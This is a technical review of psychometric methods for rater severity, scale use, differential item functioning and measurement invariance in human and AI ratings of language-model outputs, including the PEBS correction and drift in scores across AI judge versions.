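The severe and cautious raters have nearly the same average, so we can't tell them apart from this response alone, but we can from a worse one. If its quality is one logit below the question's difficulty, the neutral rater averages 1.6, the severe rater 1.3 and the cautious rater 1.9. The cautious rater therefore looks strict on good work and lenient on bad work.

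Unlike a simple offset, the model also accounts for the limits of the scale. One logit of severity lowers this response's average score by 0.4 points. The reduction is less than 0.1 points if quality is four logits above difficulty, because both raters then give a 3 most of the time.

The standard version gives all raters the same thresholds, so it doesn't represent centrality directly. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use a version that fits separate thresholds for each rater and measures centrality by how widely those thresholds vary. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates AI answers to veterinary questions, takes the same approach to ratings of how much harm a claim could do. Under the formula above, a severe rater gives lower scores, which here would mean reporting less harm, but *VetScore* uses "severity" to mean sensitivity to harm. The formula can also include AI judges. In *Rating the Raters*,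 Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) placed nine language models on a severity scale based on ratings from 11,143 people.

The model's main simplification is to assume that each rater has one fixed severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticizes the usual assumptions that a rater is equally severe toward everyone and that the order in which the rater sees the work doesn't affect severity. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the related possibility that working conditions change the state of people who label AI training data, and therefore change their labels. Comparing raters can reveal when only one has become stricter, but if all of them become stricter together, their scores look exactly as they would if the responses had become worse.

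### Why raters need to score the same responses

Suppose Ana scores ten answers, Ben scores ten others, and Ben's scores are higher. The answers he scored may have been better, or he may be more lenient. The model fits both explanations equally well. If we add one logit to the quality of every answer Ben scored and one logit to his severity, quality minus severity stays the same, and so does every predicted score. A reward model has the same kind of free constant between its scores for different prompts.

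The manual for Facets, a program that fits these models, gives an example in which pairs of judges score separate groups of people. Betty gets the highest score, which could mean that she was the most able or that she had the most lenient judges (Winsteps, *Subset reconnection*), and the data can't show which. Comparisons within each group are still valid, but all the values in one group can move up or down together without changing how well the model fits, as Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* explains.

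If Ana and Ben score some of the same answers, the gap between their scores gives an estimate of how much their severity differs. If they share no answers, a third rater, Chloe, could score some of Ana's and some of Ben's, and the model could compare Ana with Ben through her. But if everyone gives the shared answers the top mark, those scores are little help in estimating who is stricter.

Many projects can collect only one rating for most responses. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, recommend that all raters in such projects also score one common set of responses. This design gave the most precise estimates of those with few double ratings, but it was less precise than having two raters score every response. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* found that a common set works best if it is large and covers the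 whole range of scores.

Random assignment is a weaker substitute. If answers are randomly split between Ana and Ben, the two sets should be about equally good on average, so a large difference between the raters' averages probably reflects severity. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) proves a version of this for raters who score different sessions from the same batch of an AI agent's work. If assignment is random and each rater's severity is constant, the difference between their averages estimates the difference in severity. Without random assignment, it also includes any difference in how hard their sessions were.

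### A second look at OpenAI's summary ratings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings that OpenAI collected for an early project on training language models with human feedback. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, including models trained in different ways, human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. The data contain 6,312 ratings.

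Of the summaries, 371 had scores from at least two people. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. These values look low partly because raters gave so many 7s, which makes agreement by chance common. On factual accuracy, two raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time.

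Most raters had a severity near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also strongly favored the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest that developers could use these estimates to correct scores and to find raters who need more training.

The adjustment changed the ranking of the models. By raw average, T5 came first, a model trained on human-written news summaries came second, and a model trained with human feedback came third. An IRT model with no terms for raters moved the human-feedback model up to second. With the rater terms included, the human-feedback model and a smaller one also trained with human feedback ranked above every other model, including T5, and above the human-written summaries. The researchers conclude that the raw scores were misleading because some models had lenient raters and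 others had harsh or cautious ones.

There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. First, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A harsh rater would lower every model's average by a similar amount, so correcting for severity alone should barely change the ranking. Second, the researchers fitted the statistical model separately to each source's summaries, because they couldn't estimate a version that included source as a term. Separate fits can have different zero points. The shared raters could link the fits if each rater were equally severe in all of them, but each rater's estimated severity varied by source. Some of the change in ranking may come from shifts in the zero point.

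The reanalysis gives good evidence that the raters used the scale differently, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI's original ranking was wrong, because no independent measure of quality shows which ranking is right. The researchers call their results a proof of concept.

### A slope and an offset for each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, proposes a simpler correction that works with an existing reward model. The name stands for "per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage". It predicts a person's rating from the reward model's score with a straight line:

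rating = slope × reward model score + offset + error

Each rater has their own offset and their own slope, which is the rater's spread.

A line fitted to only a few ratings is unreliable, so the method pulls each rater's values toward the population average:

corrected slope = w × rater's own slope + (1 − w) × average slope

w = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true slopes across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimated slope, which shrinks as the person rates more responses. If the true slopes differ a lot and this rater's estimate is precise, w is close to 1 and the correction mostly uses the rater's own slope. If the estimate is imprecise, w is close to 0. The offset is weighted the same way, using its own variances.

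Raj tested the method on PRISM, a data set in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. The offsets have an estimated variance of 115.7 (a standard deviation of about 11 points), and single ratings scatter around the population's line by about 23.5 points. These figures give a w of about 0.56 for the offset of someone with six ratings and 0.91 for someone with fifty. If a person scores 20 points above average across six ratings, the method applies only about 11 of those points.

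To measure the benefit, Raj fitted the lines to part of each person's ratings and used them to predict the rest. The table shows the typical prediction error for 1,394 people, measured as root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses.

| Method | Error in rating points | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each rater, without shrinkage | 23.73 | −7.02% |
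| A separate line for each rater, with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

The improvement is reliable but small, at about two points on a 100-point scale. Compared with separate lines for each rater, shrinkage improved predictions for about 77% of people. It did worse than the single line for everyone when each person had only about three ratings, but better from five ratings onward. Raj also warns that shrinkage moves people with few ratings closest to the average. If those people come mainly from underrepresented groups, the method will understate how much they differ from everyone else.

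The results held up on PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were. Error fell by 9.66%. On a third data set, which Raj grouped by author, error fell by only 1.21%.

The method greatly increased the error with some base models, the language models on which the reward models were built. These tests used HelpSteer2, a data set that doesn't identify its raters, so Raj treated its five rating categories, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. When the reward model learned from coherence scores, the method cut the error on coherence by 42% with Phi-3-medium-14B, but raised it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The result for Mistral-Small-22B was inconclusive. When the reward models learned from verbosity scores instead, the error on coherence fell by about 43% with all four base models.

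The two models that failed had given nearly the same score to every response. This may explain the failures, because a slope is hard to estimate when the scores barely vary. Raj reports the pattern as an observation, not a proven cause. Because the "raters" were categories, these failures are weak evidence about differences between people. On PRISM and PluriHarms, the correction reduced the error with all three reward models Raj tried, including one based on a smaller Llama model. Still, a developer should check that the reward model's scores vary enough before fitting lines to them.

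PEBS almost never changes which response it predicts a rater will prefer. Like the rubric calibration for search results, it multiplies scores by one factor and adds a constant, which preserves their order unless the factor is negative. The factor was negative for only one of the 1,394 raters, and only slightly. The reward model chose the preferred response in 68.34% of pairs both with and without the correction.

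If Ana likes short answers and the reward model favors long ones, no line with a positive slope will correct the model's ranking for her. The line changes only the predicted size of her ratings, which matters when someone compares her ratings with Ben's or adds the two together.

### Strictness, taste and topic in PRISM

A low offset in PRISM doesn't necessarily mean that a person is strict. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked participants to write their own prompts, so two people would rarely have scored the same reply. Participants rated the replies as they arrived, on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers hid the numbers so that earlier scores wouldn't influence later ones, but they acknowledge that such ratings are less comparable between people than rankings are.

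The topics people asked about could therefore affect their offsets. Kirk and colleagues found that topics varied with identity. For example, older participants discussed elections and travel more often than younger ones, and participants from the US asked about abortion more often than people from other regions. Kirk and colleagues also found that refusals lowered scores. Someone who asks about abortion may get more refusals than someone who asks for recipes, and may give lower ratings for that reason alone.

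In principle the reward model could account for this by giving the refusals low scores. But Raj trained it on preferences between replies to the same prompt, which determine the differences between that prompt's scores but not their overall level. Raj also added a centering penalty, which pushes the average score for every prompt toward the same value. If all the replies to one person's prompts were poor, the reward model's scores for them could be too high, and the person's low ratings would then look like strictness.

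Longer conversations could also raise a person's offset, even if that person is no more lenient than others. After the first round, participants continued with the model they had rated highest, and average scores rose.

Raj's results suggest that part of the gain depends on particular conversations. In the main test, the ratings used for fitting and the ratings to be predicted could come from the same conversation. When Raj held out whole conversations, the gain fell by almost a third, from 8.58% to 5.88%. The remaining gain carries over to new conversations, but it could also come from a rater's lasting taste or interest in certain topics.

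Most of the gain comes from the offset. Correcting only the offset reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting only the slope reduced it by 0.74%. The offset's benefit remained even when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information. The method therefore works largely by learning whether a person's ratings are usually high or low, and it doesn't explain why.

The slopes are just as ambiguous. Raj reports that differences in slope on PRISM come mostly from real differences between people, not noise in their ratings. But a steep slope could mean that someone uses more of the slider, or that they care more about the qualities the reward model detects. Which explanation is right affects whether combined ratings should take the intensity of a preference into account.

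Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences differed even when their prompts were nearly identical, which is a reason to take differences in taste seriously. The prompts included "Does God exist?", asked by seven religious and seven nonreligious participants.

Having every participant rate the same 20 replies, as well as their own conversations, would separate some of these causes. If someone's offset were low in their own conversations but average on the shared replies, the likely cause would be what they had asked or the replies they had received. PluriHarms has 15,000 ratings from 100 people on 150 prompts, which means that everyone rated every prompt. The gain there can't come from people seeing different prompts.

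But having raters score the same prompts can't separate strictness from sincere opinion, and neither can the severity term in the many-facet Rasch model. A person who rates all 150 prompts as very harmful may really see more danger in them. Anchoring vignettes, which are fixed examples that everyone rates, are one attempt to tell the two apart.

### Whether higher safety scores mean worse violations

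The Rasch model and PEBS both describe each rater's scale with a few numbers. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, make weaker assumptions and ask whether a rater's higher scores correspond to more severe safety violations. They call this "responsiveness to severity", meaning the severity of the violation, not of the rater.

No one can observe the true severity of a violation, so the team compares scores with a yes-or-no reference. One version of the reference comes from trained raters who follow written guidelines, and the other comes from everyone in the crowd outside the group under study.

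Their first measure, monotonic precision area, tests whether items are more likely to be unsafe with each step up the scale. The table shows two invented groups that use a scale from 0 to 4. Each percentage is the share of items with that score that are unsafe according to the reference.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Monotonic precision area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5% | 20% | 45% | 70% | 90% | 0.73 |
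| Group B | 5% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 90% | 0.57 |

Both groups use 0 for mostly safe items and 4 for mostly unsafe ones, but in Group B an item scored 3 is no more likely to be unsafe than one scored 1. For each pair of scores, the measure calculates how far the unsafe share at the higher score exceeds the highest unsafe share at or below the lower score. It then adds up these amounts and divides the total by the maximum possible, which is 6 on this scale.

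The second measure, weighted recall area, captures broader distinctions. For each score, it multiplies the share of unsafe items that received that score by the share of safe items that received a lower score, then adds the products. The total equals the AUC without the usual half credit for ties. The team combines the two measures with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

They first applied the measures to safety ratings of AI-generated images by people grouped by ethnicity, age and gender. Measured against the trained raters, the Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision area, but their weighted recall area was similar to that of other groups. These two groups separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as others did, but their intermediate scores matched the guidelines less closely. For example, among East Asian raters as a whole, the share of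 unsafe images didn't rise consistently as scores went from 1 to 3.

When groups were compared with the rest of the crowd, the Black groups had the lowest values on both measures. They had not stood out in this way when compared with the trained raters. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgment may miss harms that historically marginalized groups perceive, while the guidelines may have covered those harms.

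The second data set contained toxicity ratings of 107,620 online comments, and the reference again came from the other raters. Groups for whom religion was important and LGBTQ+ groups had lower monotonic precision area, while groups aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores. Kendall's τ (a rank correlation), the AUC and an IRT estimate of discrimination closely followed weighted recall area but were almost unrelated to monotonic precision area, so they would not have shown the differences between neighboring scores.

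A group may get a low value because it sees severity differently from the reference, not because it rates carelessly. The change in results for Black raters shows how much the choice of reference matters. How raters use the scale also affects the value. By the team's formula, a rater who gave every safe item 0 and every unsafe item 4 would get a monotonic precision area of only 0.67, because unused scores add nothing to the total.

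Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups, but they suggest selecting the most responsive raters within each group, which has a similar risk on a smaller scale. If the reference reflects the guidelines, this selection favors the members of each group who agree with the guidelines and could remove some of the disagreement that a diverse pool is meant to capture. The team also recommends qualitative research to learn why groups differ.

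### Using written explanations

An earlier method collected such evidence along with the ratings. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, asked eight crowdworkers to judge how complete AI answers to questions about news articles were. The workers chose one of four labels, from "complete" to "missing all", and explained their choice. GPT-4 then converted each label and explanation into a score from 0 to 100, using a rubric that set how many points to deduct for each kind of omission.

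Suppose two workers notice the same missing detail, but one calls it minor and the other major. If their explanations show that they agree about the answer, the method can give their ratings similar scores. It can also give different scores to ratings from two workers who chose the same label for different reasons. Unlike PEBS, it can therefore change a rater's ranking of the responses.

Three experts applied the same rubric to 145 of the judgments. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average by a mean of 8.1 points, compared with 10.1 points for a fixed conversion of the four labels to 100, 70, 30 and 0. Most of this improvement came from better spacing between the labels. When the team ignored the individual explanations and replaced each score with the average GPT-4 score for its label, the error was 8.4 points.

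Rescaling also barely changed how much the workers agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.33 before and 0.32 after. This is consistent with Wadhwa and colleagues' aim of preserving real differences of opinion. It also suggests that differences in how the workers used the four labels caused only a small part of their disagreement about which answers were more complete.

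## Testing whether a rating question works the same way for every group

Two groups of raters may agree on most questions but differ on one, perhaps because they understand its wording differently. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning (DIF), where an "item" is a question. It differs from strictness, which lowers a rater's marks on every question. Tests for DIF are routine in education and psychology, but few researchers have applied them to ratings of AI responses.

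### Comparing answers at the same level

A differential item functioning (DIF) test matches cases on the level of the thing measured, then checks whether group membership still predicts the answer. Wallin and Huang (2026) explain in *Differential Item Functioning* that the matching is essential because groups can give different answers on average even when every question works perfectly.

Suppose two groups of raters each judge whether 100 chatbot answers are helpful. Group A's batch has 80 good answers and 20 poor ones, and Group B's has 20 good and 80 poor. Both groups say "yes" to 75% of the good answers and 25% of the poor ones. Group A therefore says "yes" 65 times and Group B 35 times. The gap disappears when we compare answers of the same quality, so there is no differential item functioning (DIF).

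With more than two levels of quality, analysts often use logistic regression:

log-odds of "yes" = b₀ + b₁ × level + b₂ × group + b₃ × (group × level)

Here group is 0 for Group A and 1 for Group B. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, the question works the same way in both groups. If only b₂ differs from zero, the odds of a "yes" differ by the same factor at every level. This is uniform DIF, which acts like an offset on a single question. If b₃ differs from zero, the size of the gap depends on the level. This is non-uniform DIF, which acts like a difference in spread. The table shows both kinds, with b₀ = 0 and b₁ = 1.

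| Chance of a "yes" | Level −1 | Level 0 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Group B, uniform DIF (b₂ = −1) | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| Group B, non-uniform DIF (b₃ = −0.5) | 38% | 50% | 62% |

With uniform DIF, Group B's odds are always 37% of Group A's, although the gap in percentage points varies from 15 to 23. With non-uniform DIF, Group B rates poor answers more generously than Group A does and good answers more harshly. These differences cancel on average, so a test without the b₃ term could miss them.

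No one can observe the level directly, so analysts usually estimate it from the answers to other questions on the form. In an exam, that estimate describes the student. In AI ratings, it could describe the response itself or a rater's opinion of the response. Matching on the response only requires both groups to rate the same responses, but any remaining difference may be sincere disagreement about them. Matching on each rater's other answers removes much of that disagreement. For example, two raters may both call a response accurate, clear and complete, while only one calls it helpful. If two groups regularly differ in this way, they probably understand "helpful" differently.

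A flagged question may still be fair. Wallin and Huang list poor translation, unfamiliar context and reliance on a secondary skill among the possible causes, and recommend inspecting the question before deciding what to do with it. The effect on a total score also depends on the other questions, because small shifts add up when they go in the same direction and can cancel when they don't.

### Same structure, same unit, same zero

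Survey researchers often test a whole questionnaire at once. They describe each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × level + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when the level rises by one unit, and the intercept is the expected answer when the level is zero. Researchers fit this model to all groups together, then require more and more of its parameters to be equal across groups. If a requirement makes the model fit much worse, measurement invariance fails at that step.

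| Step | What must be equal | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural invariance (same structure) | Which questions measure which quality | The structure only, not the scores |
| Metric invariance (same unit) | The loadings as well | How strongly the quality is related to other things |
| Scalar invariance (same zero) | The intercepts as well | Group averages |

*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that scores can't be compared at all if the structure differs between groups, because the questions may be measuring different things in each. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, which applies these steps to a European survey of values, says that once the loadings are equal, a one-unit increase means the same in every group. Comparing averages also requires equal intercepts. *The latent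 structure of depressive symptoms* treats unequal intercepts as a sign of differential item functioning (DIF).

Suppose ratings of chatbot answers from two countries pass the metric step but fail the scalar one. Researchers could still compare how much adding sources to an answer raises perceived quality in each country, but they couldn't conclude that a chatbot averaging 3.8 in one country serves its users better than one averaging 3.4 in the other.

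### Why the test needs a fixed point

Both methods assume that the level is on the same scale in every group, and the answers alone can't show whether this is true. If Group B is one point less willing to say "yes" to every question on the form, matching on the other questions won't detect the shift, because the answers to those questions have shifted too. The model will instead estimate a lower level for everything Group B rated.

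To set the scale, analysts usually assume that at least one question, called an anchor, is free of DIF. In an example from Wallin and Huang, two of five questions have uniform DIF, and the analyst mistakenly chooses one of them, Question 5, as the anchor.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Change in the group's estimated average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True DIF | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | |
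| DIF with Q5 as the anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |

Both rows predict identical answers. The wrong anchor hides the DIF in Question 5, makes three good questions look faulty and raises the group's estimated level. The difference between Questions 1 and 5 is 0.8 in both rows, so the data show that these two questions work differently relative to each other, but not which one is faulty.

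The choice of anchor matters in real data too. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) compares two groups of students who took a 13-question exam in back-to-back sessions. With the first question as the anchor, nearly all the others appeared to differ in difficulty between the groups. A procedure for choosing the anchor from the data picked Question 12 instead. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that bad anchors cause false alarms and make real DIF harder to detect.

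Some newer methods don't require analysts to name an anchor, but they rely on another assumption instead. One chooses the scale that minimizes total DIF. In the Rasch model, this means treating the median shift as zero. It gives the right answer in the example because three of the five true shifts are zero. If Question 3 had also shifted by 0.6, the median would be 0.6, and the method would wrongly flag Questions 1 and 2. Using more questions helps only if most of them work the same way in both groups.

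### Different meanings of "helpful"

These tests matter for AI training because raters are often asked vague questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in their paper *Position* that training data may not reflect genuine preferences. They point out that "helpful" could mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third.

Developers can't find this problem by checking whether raters are consistent, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will give the same answer when the same response comes up again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend differential item functioning (DIF) tests, comparisons of the factor structure across groups, or interviews about how raters understand the question. If raters disagree because they want different things, a developer might personalize the model, but if they understand the question differently,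 the developer should rewrite the question.

Testing whether a rating question works the same way for every group requires information about the raters and several questions about the same quality. In many preference data sets, raters were asked only which response is better, so there are no other answers on which to match raters across groups.

The paper's experiments measure a different problem, inconsistency within one person's ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar or identical items that the same person had rated in PRISM and PluriHarms, and called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found that 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. In one PRISM exchange, a user said "Hello" and the model offered to help. One participant saw this exchange three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

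The PluriHarms figure somewhat overstates the problem. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt really was more harmful than the other, so some of the gaps were justified. After accounting for the expected differences, the team classified 11.6% of the ratings as strongly inconsistent.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. That figure is the gap between the two halves, according to the results section, although the abstract describes it as a shift in mean ratings caused by filtering. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about half as much. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

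The scale's upper limit may explain part of this relationship, since a person who rates nearly everything above 90 has no room to be inconsistent by 15 points. The team also leaves open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. These results compare each person's ratings with that person's other ratings, not two groups at the same level, so they are not a DIF test. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency.

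### When groups prefer different models

A difference in preference between groups isn't evidence of DIF either. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 language models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models. After at least three turns, participants picked an overall winner or declared a tie, and did the same for four narrower qualities, such as communication style.

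Age divided the participants more than ethnicity or politics did. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and older. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth.

A rater's strictness can't explain these changes, because it cancels out when the rater compares two models. But older and younger people may want different things from a chatbot, talk about different topics or have different ideas of what makes a model better. Petrova and colleagues model the group effects as preferences, and their ranks don't test whether the questions worked the same way at every age.

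Tie rates give one reason to check whether a rating question works the same way for every age group. Participants of all ages declared ties 17–20% of the time when judging communication style, but ties on core task performance rose from 32% in the youngest group to 39% in the oldest. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what a model should be able to do. A test for differential item functioning could take comparisons where older and younger participants gave the same answers about the other qualities, and check whether age still predicts their answer about task performance. It would also need to account for the topics they chose.

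Everyone in *PluriHarms* (2026) rated the same prompts, so differences in topic can't explain the differences between groups. The paper reports that people who had seen more toxic content online tended to give higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. These characteristics and their combinations explained only about 7% of the variation in ratings. Because there was only one harm question per prompt, a differential item functioning (DIF) test can't show why the groups differ.

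### Tests on human raters

Direct DIF tests of the preference data used to train chatbots appear very rare. The closest examples come from hate speech research, where raters often answer several questions about each comment.

In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) tested whether a rater's severity depended on which group a comment targeted. They used 50,000 social media comments that about 10,000 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Psychometricians call such a change in severity differential rater functioning, because it is a change in how a rater behaves, not in how a question works.

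The researchers fitted the many-facet Rasch model separately to comments about Black people and comments about white people, keeping the difficulty of each question fixed. They then compared each rater's severity in the two fits. After accounting for how hateful the comments were, the typical Black rater's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring ratings were 1.42 times as high for comments targeting Black people as for those targeting white people. For the typical white rater, the ratio was 0.97.

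The comparison between these ratios is more reliable than either ratio alone, because the two fits can have different zero points. Shifting one zero point would multiply every rater's ratio by the same factor, so the typical Black rater's ratio would still be almost 1.5 times the typical white rater's. Sachdeva and colleagues call the pattern "sensitivity" rather than "bias" because there is no agreed correct rating. Black raters may have noticed insults that white raters missed.

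*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) tested measurement invariance in hate speech ratings across age groups and personality types. It found failures of strict invariance, which requires errors of equal size in addition to equal loadings and intercepts. Researchers can still compare averages if only the size of the errors differs, but the result shows that people's answers varied systematically with age and personality.

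Similar work on AI judges is also at an early stage. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) suggests DIF tests as future work for studying known biases, such as a judge's preference for its own writing or for longer answers.

### AI raters on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol used the same hate speech questions to compare nine AI models with people. They fixed the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question at the values estimated from human ratings, then measured how the models departed from those values.

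All nine models labeled content as hateful more readily than the median person. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to do so less readily (capability had a correlation of 0.52 with severity, the study's term for reluctance to label content as hateful).

The researchers then allowed each model's severity to vary by question, which is in effect a DIF test of AI models against people. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 showed a significant difference. Every model was more likely to apply the overall "hate speech" label than its general severity predicted. Most were less likely than predicted to call a comment dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. The examples with the largest disagreements suggest that the models interpreted the questions about extreme content more literally than people did, and "hate speech" more broadly.

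On those three questions about extreme content, the answer options didn't work as an ordered scale for the models. Moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than moving up to "agree" does. In the models' ratings, some higher steps required a less hateful comment than lower ones, so some options were never the most likely answer at any level of hatefulness. The models still agreed well with each other about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. The genocide question's original five categories hadn't worked well for human raters either, so they had already been reduced to two in the data set.

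When the researchers reversed the order of the questions and put genocide first, the four least capable of the nine models became significantly less likely to choose a more hateful rating. Their odds of choosing the higher of two neighboring ratings were 1.31 to 1.84 times as high in the original order as in the reversed order.

The models' standards also depended on which group a comment targeted, with significant differences in 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group. All nine models labeled comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than expected, and they generally did so less readily for comments about gay people.

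Despite these differences, the models and people ranked the comments similarly. When Sachdeva and Boudol built a separate scale from the models' ratings alone, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.916 with those on the human scale. A developer could use either scale to find the most hateful comments and get similar results. But removing comments above a fixed cutoff could lead to quite different decisions on the two scales, and the effects could vary with the group targeted.

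The test measures departures from human ratings, and these aren't necessarily errors. As usual with such tests, it would also miss a model that interpreted all ten questions more broadly than people do, because the model would only appear less severe. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes how human and AI judges can agree about quality but find different cases hard to judge, a related difference that overall scores can hide.

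### New versions of an AI judge

Updating an AI judge can have the same effect as replacing one group of raters with another. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested this by having old and new versions score the same essays, so any difference had to come from the judges. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

Twelve AI judges scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it, a spread of 219 points. The human scores came from essay-correction websites that don't document their raters, so it is unclear how well they represent the official standard, but this doesn't affect the spread between the AI judges. On four sets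 of English essays, the AI judges' averages spanned 15–33% of the score range, while the averages of two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the range.

All five version changes in the study shifted the scores by more than chance would explain.

| Version change | Shift in average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
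| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see its students' average fall by 133 points even if their writing hadn't changed.

Two of Sunkavalli's predictions failed. The first was that updates would change a judge's severity without changing how well it agreed with people. Agreement also changed in four of the five cases, so developers who monitor it might notice an update. The second was that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. The correction changed some rankings, but by no more than chance could explain.

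The offset also varied with essay quality, much as in non-uniform DIF. On average, the AI judges scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this is a statistical artifact, because an essay is more likely to land in the top fifth if its human rater was generous. The English essays had two human raters, so Sunkavalli could group essays by one rater's scores and compare the AI judges with the other's. The pattern remained in two of the four essay sets, was absent in another and reversed in the last. Where the pattern remains, no single offset can correct the scores of both weak and strong writers.

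Sunkavalli also tested corrections based on 100 essays with human scores. Subtracting each judge's average error reduced the typical error on other ENEM essays from 191 points to 160, and adjusting the spread as well reduced it to 154. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays despite passing human scores. Subtracting its average error reduced this to 10%, but also passed 16% of essays that should have failed. To detect future shifts, Sunkavalli suggests having both versions score the same small set of essays. Twenty essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five changes, but the 19-point shift in Opus required about 100.

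## Anchoring vignettes and cultural differences in scale use

People in different countries often use rating scales differently, even when they hold similar opinions. Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) in single questions tend to miss this, because a habit such as avoiding the top score affects every question. Survey researchers have tried to measure such habits directly with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions that everyone rates. The same method might correct ratings of AI responses, but only if people from every culture see the same quality in the example responses they all rate.

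### Response styles

A response style is a habit of favoring certain answers regardless of the question's content. Some people favor the ends of the scale (extreme responding), some favor the middle (midpoint responding), and some agree with most statements (acquiescence). Baumgartner and Weijters, in *Methodological issues in cross-cultural research*, conclude that these habits vary most consistently with individualism. People in individualist countries tend to show more extreme responding, and less acquiescence and midpoint responding, than people in collectivist countries.

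Cultural differences in response style are moderate. *Identifying differences in the experience of (in)authenticity* compared about 520 Western, South Asian, East Asian and South-East Asian participants. Cultural group explained 9% of the variation in extreme responding and 11% of the variation in acquiescence, so most of the variation was within groups. Response styles also differ between neighboring countries. *Clusters of cultures* cites evidence of more acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England.

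Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Culture is Everywhere* that response styles inevitably affect the human feedback used to train and evaluate AI models. They cite a study in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred middling satisfaction scores, while Americans readily gave high ones. A preference for the middle of the scale might also help explain why HelpSteer3 annotators' scores on multilingual prompts stayed so close to 0, although the data can't separate it from the other explanations.

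Language can produce similar patterns. According to Baumgartner and Weijters, people use the ends of a scale more and the midpoint less when they answer in their native language than when they answer in English as a second language. People also choose a label less often when its wording is unfamiliar, as with "fortement d'accord", a literal French translation of "strongly agree". If French annotators rarely use the top category, the translation of its label may be the cause.

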